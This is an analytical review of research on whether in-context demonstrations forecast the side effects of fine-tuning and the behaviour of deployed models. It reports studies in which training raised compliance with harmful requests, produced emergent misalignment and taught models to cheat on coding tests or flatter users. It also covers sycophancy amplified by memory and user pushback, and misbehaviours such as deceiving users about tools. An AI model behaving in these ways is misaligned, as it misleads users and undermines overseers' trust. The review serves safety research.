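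### Strings from an invented grammar

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier comparisons disagreed because many were unfair. They set three conditions for a fair comparison. The task must be precisely defined, without instructions that one model might follow better than another. Both methods must get the same examples and be judged at their best setting. The score must mean the same thing for both methods.

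The researchers met the first condition by using artificial languages. A grammar expands symbols step by step into strings of digits or other tokens. For example, one symbol might become "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability. Each model is given up to 1,024 valid strings, either in its prompt or in fine-tuning, without instructions. To meet the second condition, the researchers kept the best of 50 passes through the data in fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions in the prompt.

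The third condition is the subtle one. The usual score is the loss, the average surprise per token:

loss(s) = −(1/|s|) Σ log P(sᵢ | earlier tokens),

where |s| is the length of the string s. A low loss on valid strings proves little, since the loss also falls on invalid strings that resemble them. Ghosh and colleagues therefore took valid strings, changed one token in each so as to break the grammar, and asked how well the loss separated the two kinds. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every valid string has a lower loss than every invalid one.

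One study compared fine-tuning and in-context learning in 18 open base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on about 512 examples brought every model's score above 0.99. In-context learning scores varied much more, averaging 0.78 for the Qwen family and 0.59 for Llama 3 with up to 32 examples. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning did better in most models, though in-context learning came close in a few, such as Mistral 7B. On related languages, made by changing rules in the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

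Researchers compared the biases of fine-tuning and in-context learning by correlating the losses from the two methods on the same test strings. A high correlation means that strings with low loss under one method also tend to have low loss under the other. The correlations were positive but always below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The researchers concluded that the two methods start with similar biases, which diverge as the model learns the language better under each method.

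Part of that pattern would arise anyway. With no examples, the two methods are the same model, so their losses agree perfectly. With a few, both losses still largely reflect which strings the pretrained model already predicts well. Learning then removes variation across strings that was common to both methods, which can lower the correlation by itself. Suppose each loss is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.30 and a method-specific part with a standard deviation of 0.15. The correlation is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0225), or 0.80. If learning shrinks the shared part's standard deviation to 0.10, the correlation drops to 0.31, even though the method-specific parts have not grown.

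The falling correlation shows that agreement on a few examples can't be extrapolated to many, but it doesn't show which rules the two methods prefer, because two learners could find the same strings difficult for different reasons.

### Why the results differ

The three main comparisons asked models to do quite different things.

| Material | Largest set of examples | What the test requires | Better method |
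|---|---|---|---|
| Number pairs | 400 pairs | Labelling other points on the same grid | Neither, on accuracy |
| Invented facts | 3,600 short texts | Using facts in a new form or combination | Usually the prompt |
| Invented grammars | 1,024 strings | Recognising strings of the same kind | Usually fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning works well when there is plenty of training data and the test resembles it. Prompting works well when the model has to recombine facts it was given, probably because they are all in its context when it answers. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation similar to taking a derivative and gave the model worked examples. In-context learning did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

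Earlier studies also disagree. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) found that models were much better at picking up hidden patterns in a task from prompts than from fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used thousands of times as many examples. Ghosh and colleagues object that the fine-tuning in this comparison made only one pass through the data. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuned models can generalise well to unfamiliar data when both methods use models of the same size. Ghosh and colleagues got the same result on Mosbach and colleagues' dataset of sentence pairs, but not on their own artificial languages. So even a careful ranking of the two methods may hold for only one kind of data.

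The findings on bias still conflict. Confavreux and colleagues saw the clearest differences between the two methods with few examples, while Ghosh and colleagues found the most similarity there. Their different measures explain most of this conflict. A few number pairs don't determine the answers for most of the grid, so a map of those answers shows each method's biases. But seeing a few strings barely changes the probabilities the model assigns to other strings, so the losses mostly reflect the model that both methods started from.

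The number pairs are more relevant to someone using underspecified demonstrations, because they show which of several possible rules a model follows. They also show that equal accuracy is not evidence of the same biases.

### Inherited from pretraining, or added by the prompt?

These differences may mean that prompting measures inherited biases better than fine-tuning does. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so whatever the model learned in pretraining is still intact when it answers. Fine-tuning, as Chlon and Huang point out, must alter the same weights that hold the pretrained model. On this view, the prompted model has a stronger tendency to compare numbers because it keeps an inherited bias that fine-tuning partly overwrites.

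In some experiments, what a model learned from a prompt depended heavily on what pretraining had prepared it for. Gao and Gao found that a model could learn a labelling from its prompt only if it already represented the relevant distinction internally. It never learned to label words by their third letter, for example, however many demonstrations it saw. The link is correlational, though writing the missing distinction into the network by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Ghosh and colleagues found that in-context learning was worst when the strings used tokens that are rare in pretraining data, while fine-tuning worked much better on them.

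Alternatively, prompts may introduce biases of their own, which a researcher probing the model would mistake for inherited ones. The alternating labels are the best example, because the same pairs in a different order gave a completely different result. The preference for late demonstrations is another example.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports that six base models with up to 8 billion parameters classified at most 12% of descriptions of dogs correctly when all eight demonstrations in the prompt had the label "cat", compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were five nonsense words instead, the models gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. These results are limited evidence of a difference between prompting and fine-tuning, because Liu did not fine-tune the models on the same examples, which might well have taught them the same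 habit. The models' behaviour is also consistent with the prompts, since "always answer cat" fits the first perfectly and using only the labels shown is a reasonable reading of the second.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers encoded the right answer almost every time, but later layers replaced it with the label from the prompt. So a model's answer in context can fail to reflect what it learned in pretraining, even when that knowledge is active inside the network.

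The two readings overlap, because a model learns how to read prompts during pretraining. A model that continues an alternating pattern was presumably trained on text containing many such patterns. For measurement, it is more useful to ask whether a bias concerns the task or the layout of the prompt. The bias towards the diagonal concerns the task, and it also appeared, more weakly, in fine-tuning. The tendency to alternate concerns the layout and should disappear when the examples are shuffled. The reuse of seen values is harder to classify. It could be a general assumption that similar inputs have similar labels, or a side effect of looking up matching tokens in the prompt.

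Fine-tuning isn't a neutral standard either, because it can add biases of its own, such as a preference for names that had been answers. The model can also overfit the training examples, which Akata and colleagues suspected had happened when they trained models on smooth functions.

Researchers could separate the readings better by changing the inherited bias and testing both methods. They could continue pretraining one copy of an open model on text full of number comparisons, and another on similar text without them, then teach both copies the 30° task in shuffled prompts and by fine-tuning. If prompts show inherited biases more clearly, the copies should differ more in context than after fine-tuning. If the pull towards the diagonal comes mainly from the way models read prompts, the extra text should have little effect on that pull. None of the comparisons above altered a language model's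 pretraining in this way.

The answer may also depend on post-training. Ghosh and colleagues tested only base models. Hunter and colleagues found that the side effects of examples in a prompt resembled those of supervised fine-tuning much more closely in a base model than in its instruction-tuned version.

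## Can in-context results forecast the effects of fine-tuning?

Training that sounds harmless can have side effects that a developer would want to know about beforehand. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on cooperative answers, all three became more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. If examples in a prompt have the same side effects as fine-tuning, a developer could find them by putting a handful of the training examples in a prompt and asking some test questions.

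### How the experiment worked

Besides cooperation and power-seeking, the 24 traits include agreeableness, narcissism, claiming to be sentient and caring about aesthetics. Each trait has at least 100 test questions and 50 training questions, which come with written answers that strongly express the trait. Answers that show one trait often hint at others, so the researchers scored every answer for all the traits and replaced questions that mixed them too much.

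They then raised one trait at a time, in four ways:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation
- eight demonstrations, each a training question with its answer
- SFT on all 50 training answers
- reinforcement learning, with the trait's score as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only the two Qwen models got demonstrations, and only the two instruction-tuned models got system prompts.

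Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for every trait. For a trait B, the model's overall score is

z_B = (1/σ_B) × average of log[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)],

where s is the score on one test question and σ_B is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 98 counts for slightly more than a rise from 50 to 80 (1.52 against 1.37, before dividing by σ_B). The spillover from trait A to trait B is then

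S(A→B) = z_B after raising A − z_B before.

It was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the trait the researchers were trying to raise.

Each forecast's score was its Spearman rank correlation with the fine-tuning spillover across all pairs of different traits. The correlation is 1 if the forecast puts the pairs in the right order, and about 0 if it is unrelated to the outcome. Only the order counts, so a forecast that is ten times too small for every pair can still score 1. A good score therefore doesn't show that the forecast can predict whether a side effect will be large enough to worry about.

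### What predicted the side effects

The spillover from eight demonstrations predicted the spillover from fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.67 on the base model and 0.16 on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. One ranking therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation) on the base model and under 3% on the tuned one.

| Forecast of fine-tuning spillover | Models it was scored on | Rank correlation |
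|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same data | All three | 0.71 |
| Eight demonstrations | Base Qwen | 0.67 |
| System prompt | Tuned Qwen, Nemotron | 0.58 |
| Average drift | All three | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | All three | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | All three | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | All three | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | All three | about 0.24 |
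| Eight demonstrations | Tuned Qwen | 0.16 |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the rows cover different models and Claude's score also includes runs that lowered a trait.

Fine-tuning a different model on the same data gave the best forecast. This method is also realistic, since someone who can't train a closed model can often train an open one. Running 50 examples through a small model takes very little compute.

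Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts from the questions, system prompts and scoring rules, without seeing the results. The researchers told it to assume various theories of how training generalises, and its forecasts were about as accurate with no theory as with the best one. Forecasts based on human personality were slightly less accurate. One was that cooperation would make the models more agreeable and less punitive, but it had the opposite effect.

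### Why drift is the baseline to beat

Some traits change in much the same way whichever trait the training is meant to raise. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. To forecast S(A→B), they average the spillover onto B from all the other fine-tuning runs on the same model:

drift forecast = mean of S(A′→B), over every trait A′ other than A and B.

In the tuned Qwen model, fine-tuning on average raised claims of sentience by 0.72, raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered care for the user by 0.99. A forecaster who predicted these averages for every training set would often be right without looking at it.

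A prediction that ignores the trained trait can therefore reach a correlation of 0.58. System prompts only matched this. Demonstrations reached 0.67 on the base model, but the 0.58 for drift pools three models, so the comparison doesn't establish that demonstrations did better than drift on the base model. A fairer test would subtract the drift from the observed spillover, subtract the average effect of demonstrations from the in-context spillover, and correlate what remains. This would show whether the demonstrations provide any information about the particular trait.

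Drift is impractical for forecasting because estimating it takes many fine-tuning runs on the model in question. But its direction may be easier to guess. Across the 24 traits, the tuned Qwen model's drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the tuned one. Fine-tuning on almost any trait moved the assistant back towards its state before post-training. Some of this correlation could come from a general pull towards the middle of the scale, since a trait that starts near the top has more room to fall. Controlling for the starting level reduced the correlation to 0.72, which is still high.

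Anyone with access to both the base and tuned versions of a model could measure a trait in each and predict that fine-tuning will move the tuned model towards the base one. So far the evidence for this rule comes from a single pair of models.

Fine-tuning on data designed to raise no trait in particular also changed the tuned Qwen model in similar directions, but by less. Care for the user, for example, fell by 0.34 instead of 0.99. Fine-tuning itself therefore explains only part of the drift, and the rest may come from something the trait datasets have in common, possibly the model that wrote the answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B moved towards the traits of the model whose answers it learned from, with a correlation of 0.90 when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and 0.38 when Nemotron did.

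In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves. They then tested whether the models chose replies that fit the same belief in other kinds of question. In the three models that also had a neutral control, training on unemotional replies made the models choose replies that fit the belief of being worthy 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Training on reactions written from that belief added only another 5 to 17 points. Without the control, most of this drift would have looked like an effect of the belief.

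### Why did demonstrations fail on the tuned model?

Drift may explain this. Fine-tuning seems to undo some of the post-training, while demonstrations may raise the intended trait without bringing back the rest of the base model's character. The base model has no assistant training to undo, so the two methods would be expected to differ less there. This explanation fits the numbers well, but system prompts also leave the weights unchanged, and they reached 0.58. That figure includes Nemotron, so it doesn't rule the explanation out.

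Another possibility is that post-training makes models respond less to demonstrations. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used four demonstrations to get models to answer in French, in bullet points, like a pirate or like a grumpy critic. The average gain, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, was 0.56 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for the instruction-tuned version. For Gemma-2-2B, the gains were 0.52 and 0.09. Fine-tuning worked about equally well on both versions of each model. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also found that instruction tuning generally lowers accuracy on tasks where a model has to adapt to the examples in its prompt.

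However, some of the weakness in the French-and-pirates experiment comes from the scoring. For the pirate and the critic, Gröger and colleagues measured how closely a response matched the wording of a reference answer, so a response could sound like a pirate and still score badly. The tuned Qwen3.5-9B, the model Hunter and colleagues used, did respond well, with a gain of 0.52.

Hunter and colleagues excluded any run that barely moved its own trait. Demonstrations failed for two traits on the base model and six on the tuned model. This increase could be evidence of weakening, but fine-tuning also failed for five traits on the tuned model, including four of the same six. Perhaps the assistant was already so agreeable and caring that neither method could raise those traits much. The exclusions also mean that the correlation of 0.16 comes from training 17 traits and the correlation of 0.67 from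 training 22, so the two don't cover quite the same experiment.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives better causal evidence that post-training can make a model harder to steer, though it concerns instructions. Models were trained towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The longer they were trained, the more often they failed to answer from the other side when told to. This was mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer fitted the instruction, and training them only to recognise it restored much of the lost ability. But system prompts failed for only one trait on the tuned Qwen model, so a general loss of steerability can't be the main problem there.

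Eight demonstrations may be too few. Bigelow and colleagues found that behaviour changes with the logarithm of the number of examples, with a sharp transition that can take dozens of examples. The base model also had only eight, so this explanation works only if the tuned model needs more than the base model does. Putting all 50 training examples in the prompt would test this explanation and give in-context learning and fine-tuning the same number of examples.

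The researchers also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, with one random seed. Wu and colleagues used three seeds for four of their models and got similar average shifts, but averages are more stable than the spillover between two particular traits. Noise weakens correlations, so it could explain some of the gap.

Noise probably can't account for all of the difference between the tuned and base models. Spillover from demonstrations had a correlation of 0.54 between the two Qwen models, and spillover from fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, which is closer agreement than very noisy measurements could produce. If the errors are independent, noise should multiply the correlation between the two methods by no less than about 0.54 × 0.69, or 0.37. The tuned model's observed correlation of 0.16 would therefore be at most roughly 0.43 without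 noise (0.16 / 0.37). This is still well below the 0.67 observed on the base model, which noise can only have lowered.

So the tuned model's demonstrations seem to have produced the intended trait but with different side effects from fine-tuning. This is plausible given what Gröger and colleagues found when they split each method's effect inside the network into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. The constant part accounted for most of what fine-tuning achieved but less of what demonstrations achieved, and the two methods' constant parts pointed in almost unrelated directions. This held across 18 models, including base models, so it explains why the methods can differ but not why the tuned model was so much worse.

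Wu and colleagues compared training models on a belief with describing the belief in the prompt. The description mostly made the models choose replies that resembled its wording, and controlling for this similarity reduced the description's specific effect from 0.28 to 0.02. In the trained models, the effect of the belief remained under the same control.

A control with eight neutral exchanges in the prompt would be useful for the Qwen experiment. In Tülu 3, even unrelated examples suppressed a habit learned in post-training. If neutral exchanges also shift the tuned Qwen model's traits, some of the measured spillover is not caused by the trait in the demonstrations.

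### Results carry over poorly to reinforcement learning

Hunter and colleagues used GRPO for the reinforcement-learning runs. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The side effects of SFT and GRPO correlated at only 0.42, even though both methods changed the weights of the same models to raise the same traits.

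The best forecast of GRPO's side effects on a model came from its effects on other models, at 0.63. The mirrored effect, which uses the spillover from B to A to predict the spillover from A to B, was next at 0.56. System prompts reached 0.52, and demonstrations did no better. For SFT, the mirrored effect reached only 0.18, so this symmetry doesn't hold for both kinds of training.

The training text is a likely reason for the difference. In SFT, the model learns from 50 written answers, including any tone, confidence or manners they convey. The demonstrations come from the same set, so they share these traits. In GRPO, the model is not given the written answers and only gets a score for its own. Part of the agreement between demonstrations and SFT may therefore come from the shared text, which does not help forecast the effects of reinforcement learning. Akata and colleagues' number experiments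 also gave different results for the two kinds of training.

### Forecasts from activations

Someone with a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Several groups have used activations to forecast emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice.

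Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, forecast which requests a model will answer harmfully after fine-tuning on flawed data. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the model on the flawed training prompts and averaged the activations. They then ran it on 822 ordinary user requests and measured how far each request's activations were from that average. After fine-tuning, requests closer to the average got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. The correlation was −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning, so the pattern came from the training.

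The correlation of −0.73 is across groups of up to 20 requests with similar distances. Averaging within groups removes most of the noise. With a linear relationship and normally distributed noise, a correlation of about −0.23 across single requests would produce −0.73 across groups of 20. The method is therefore much better at identifying which kinds of request are risky than at predicting the answer to a single request. It also failed when the researchers reworded a question or added random tokens to the end, even though such changes could greatly alter the harmfulness. The researchers report results from the best layer for each model, though many other layers gave a similar pattern.

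Li and colleagues also tried demonstrations, putting eight harmful answers in the prompt. Harmfulness then rose with distance, with an average correlation of +0.43 across four models. In the fine-tuned versions of those models, harmfulness on the same requests fell with distance, with an average correlation of about −0.75. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply give a model an evil persona.

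This comparison does not fairly test whether demonstrations can forecast fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models learned from insecure code, while the demonstrations were harmful answers to open-ended questions. The researchers measured distance from the code in both cases. If the prompted models misbehaved most on requests similar to their demonstrations, those requests would probably be far from the code, which would produce this positive correlation. A fair test would put examples of the insecure code in the prompt.

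*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether a habit will spread beyond the system prompt used in training. The researchers trained 120 models to mention goblins, flatter users, cheat on coding tests or reason briefly, each under one of 15 system prompts. The further a prompt's activations were from the model's default ones, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt. The correlation between distance and confinement was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Moving a prompt's activations closer to the default before training made the habits spread more widely, which suggests that distance affects how far they spread.

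Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training on one value changes others, which is the question closest to Hunter and colleagues'. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, they trained four base models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, using SFT and DPO separately, and measured the effect on 66 values. Before training, they represented each value as the difference between a model's activations on responses that support it and on responses that oppose it. The similarity between two values' representations predicted how training on one affected the other with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the similarity between written descriptions of the values.

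Representing each value by the text of its supporting and opposing responses worked substantially better than using descriptions, though not as well as using activations. Examples of behaviour thus seem to contain information about side effects that the name of a value doesn't. This supports using examples in forecasting, even though the method doesn't use them as demonstrations.

Similarity is symmetric, so it can't fully predict side effects that may differ by direction. Liu and colleagues estimate that even a perfect symmetric forecast would reach only 0.89 on their data, but 0.45 is still well below that limit.

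Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict how much fine-tuning will change a model's behavior. They average the original model's activations over the training examples, add a scaled copy of that average to its activations while it answers test questions, and treat its answers as a forecast of the fine-tuned model's. This takes roughly a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning. The training data looked harmless, but some of it encouraged a preference, such as one for pandas. Neither a keyword search nor a review of the data by GPT-4o found anything.

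The results for Qwen3-14B varied enormously. The table shows how often the model named each favourite, in percent.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are close, the third is far too low, and the last is in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of scaling factors and reported the best result, which makes the method look better than it would be for someone who didn't yet know the outcome.

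### Forecasts from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) presents a forecaster that uses only text and records of earlier training runs to estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. Most of the other studies don't build this drift baseline into the question.

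A language model first searches the dataset and writes a report on anything that might corrupt the trained model. Another step turns the report into two scores, one for how strongly the data encourages a given failure and one for how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines these scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier runs and how often the model already shows it.

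On five models stronger than any used to fit the regression, the forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC is the probability that the forecaster ranks a randomly chosen case with an increase above a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is chance. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they read samples of the data and gave a probability. Models asked to forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Self-prediction also worked poorly for Hunter and colleagues.

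The probabilities themselves were only moderately informative. Their average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.172 for always answering 22%, the share of test cases with an increase. The outcomes also come from multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match its behavior in open conversation.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up 0.80, −0.73, 0.67 and 0.45 and declare a winner, but these numbers answer different questions.

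| Forecast | What it needs | What it predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Prompts and responses | Order of side effects on other traits | 0.67 (base), 0.16 (tuned) |
| Distance from training data | Activations | Which groups of requests get harmful answers | −0.73 |
| Distance from default prompt | Activations | Whether a habit stays with its system prompt | 0.72 and 0.59 |
| Value representations | Activations | Order of effects on other values | 0.45 |
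| Injected average activations | Activations | How often a preference appears | Errors from 2 to 80 points |
| Reading the data | Training text, earlier runs | Whether a failure increases | AUROC 0.80 |

An AUROC of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.67 are on different scales, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean a better forecast. If the forecasts for positive and negative cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.80 with 22% positive cases corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44. The distance score would shrink considerably if it covered single requests.

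Even the 0.67 and the 0.45, which both concern the order of side effects, come from different traits, models and ways of scoring. Ranking the methods would require testing them all on the same training runs, with drift subtracted. Almost all the evidence comes from SFT, with DPO in one study, so we can't infer much about reinforcement learning from any of these scores.

### When demonstrations are still worth using

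Demonstrations are most useful when a forecaster has training examples and can only exchange text with the model. Chen and colleagues point out that activation methods can't be run on proprietary models, which made up much of their test set. Their own method avoids this problem, but it must learn from records of many earlier fine-tuning runs. Demonstrations don't need those records, and they test the actual model.

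System prompts also need only text, and they are the safer choice for an instruction-tuned model if one can name the trait, but often one can't. Nobody who looked at the cooperative answers would have thought to write a system prompt about helping with harmful requests, and a dataset of customer conversations may have no obvious trait to name. Demonstrations are useful in these cases because nobody has to describe the examples first. They also suit base models, which aren't trained to follow system prompts, and they performed best on those models.

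In-context results can also help predict how well a model will do a task after fine-tuning, which is an easier question. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that the best few-shot score picked the better of two small models about 70% of the time, while the usual measure of how well a model predicts text did worse than chance.

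To forecast the effects of fine-tuning a tuned model behind an API, a forecaster could first test the in-context method on an open model. They would prompt the open model with examples from the planned training data, fine-tune it on the same data, and compare the two sets of side effects with each other and with those of a neutral training run. If the prompted examples predict the fine-tuning side effects no better than the neutral run does, in-context results from the closed model deserve little weight, and the open model's fine-tuning results are probably a better forecast anyway.

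## How far do in-context results predict behaviour with real users?

Forecasts about behaviour with real users are harder to check than forecasts about fine-tuning, which a researcher can test by fine-tuning the model. Checking a forecast about users requires records of what people asked a deployed assistant and how it replied, and developers hold most of those records. In-context probes also differ more from deployment than from fine-tuning. A typical probe is a short prompt of labelled examples, while a product surrounds the user's message with other material that can change how much an inherited bias affects the reply.

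| What a product adds or changes | Effect on an inherited bias |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Can strengthen it |
| Long conversation | Tends to weaken the model's starting opinions |
| Memory of the user | Often strengthens a tendency to agree with the user |
| Retrieved documents | Strengthen or weaken it, depending on their slant |
| Tools | Unknown, but they make new kinds of misbehaviour possible |
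| Clear instructions | Usually weaken it |
| Model updates | Can move it either way |

### Evidence for each difference

Where information appears in a prompt can affect how biased a model's answers are. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models details about the user, such as that the user was a Christian, and asked them to describe various demographic groups. In every model, the descriptions were more biased when the details were in the system prompt than in the user's message, and the gap grew with model size. A probe that puts everything in the user's message could therefore underestimate bias in a product that puts customer details in its system prompt.

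Long conversations can change a model's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. The actions they chose changed in about 40% of cases for both models. Reading had a smaller effect. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

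Some of those answers would have changed anyway, since models often answer the same question differently when asked twice. The debate opponents were also language models told to argue a side for ten rounds, which few users would do.

A model may change its answer just because a user disagrees. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine and then contradicted their answers, and the models changed 15–34% of them. The study's other figures are hard to reconcile. Right answers became wrong in 19.4% of trials and wrong ones became right in 6.1%, which should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3 points.

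The best evidence from real people concerns chatbot memory. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 people, who made 90 queries each on average. Five models answered requests for personal advice with and without context from these conversations, and another model judged whether each reply found any fault with the user. A short profile drawn from the person's chats made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable and Claude Sonnet 4 33% more agreeable, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The requests for advice came from the researchers' own test set rather than from the participants' chats.

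*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found, in synthetic conversations where users expressed misconceptions, that memory systems made five models more sycophantic than the plain chat history did. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation. Perhaps this step keeps the user's mistaken belief and drops the assistant's correction.

Retrieved documents can create a bias that testing the model without them would miss. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, used questions that don't contain enough information to settle the answer. In one, a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that reverse the stereotype. On questions about gender, the 72-billion-parameter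 instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 scored −0.5 without documents and 12.2 with ten stereotyped documents.

Stereotyped documents raised the score of all 16 models, and documents with reversed stereotypes lowered it for 13. The effect was much weaker when the text made the answer clear. With the film and restaurant reviews, too, the bias had the most influence when the evidence was ambiguous.

Balanced documents don't necessarily solve the problem. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), which gives models one article each from the left, centre and right, points out that an answer has to condense many facts into a few. Which side's facts the answer includes then depends on how the model tends to select them.

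There is little evidence on whether tools strengthen or weaken a model's preference between rules. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the descriptions of a set of tools without changing what an agent could do with them. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the description. This is a large effect on competence, but it doesn't show how tools affect that preference. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether agents discriminate, but it never runs a tool, so the model can only ask for more information and then has to decide without it.

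Clear instructions usually weaken a bias, though some failed to do so in GPT-3. Model updates can also make any measurement out of date. For example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it agreed with users too readily, so a sycophancy score from that version would soon have described a model no longer in use.

### From a score to a rate

To carry a probe's result over to a product, one needs to know how often each kind of situation occurs:

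rate in use = Σ_c P(c) × P(biased reply | c),

where c is a context, P(c) is the share of conversations in that context, and the last term is the rate of biased replies within it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bias appears in 82% of ambiguous requests and that 5% of conversations contain such a request. In 60% of those conversations the user also gives a clear instruction, which cuts the rate to 30%. If the bias never appears elsewhere, the overall rate is

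0.05 × (0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 0.30) = 0.0254,

or about 2.5%. That is far below 82%, but it would still be about 25,000 conversations in every million.

The overall rate depends at least as much on the shares as on the score. In the earlier example with three sets of demonstrations, a score of 82% had an interval from 54% to 100%. Varying the score across that interval changes the overall rate here only from 2.0% to 2.9%. If the share of ambiguous conversations could be between 1% and 10%, the overall rate could be between 0.5% and 5.1%. Someone with a rough score and no logs would therefore learn more about the overall rate from a sample of conversations than from a better probe.

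A model with a better probe score can also do worse in use. Suppose a second model shows the bias in 60% of ambiguous requests, less often than the first, but clear instructions cut that rate only to 55%. By the formula, its overall rate is 2.85%, which is higher than the first model's.

Rates do vary this much between contexts. In *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), GPT-4o gave toxic responses to 18.1% of one set of benchmark prompts and to none when it summarised dialogues. Stereotypes were more common in the summaries (8.9%) than in responses to benchmark prompts (2.9%). A developer of a summarising tool who relied on the benchmark would have overestimated toxicity and underestimated stereotyping.

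Rankings of models may not carry over either. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users, and exercises for learners of English. Using the short tests to pick the least biased of seven models was no better than chance at finding the one that was least biased on the writing tasks. The rankings also mostly differed from one writing task to another, so realism alone didn't make a test's results generalise. The models are old, and seven is a small number for comparing rankings, but the result is a reason to be cautious about generalising from labelled reviews to ordinary writing.

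### Forecasts checked against real conversations

OpenAI has tested a way to estimate the whole sum at once. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The conversations were a random sample of eligible traffic, so each context appeared about as often as it did in use. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

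The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out. Thirteen misbehaviours changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5 and were also covered by an older OpenAI test. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of them. The older tests, made from prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct for seven.

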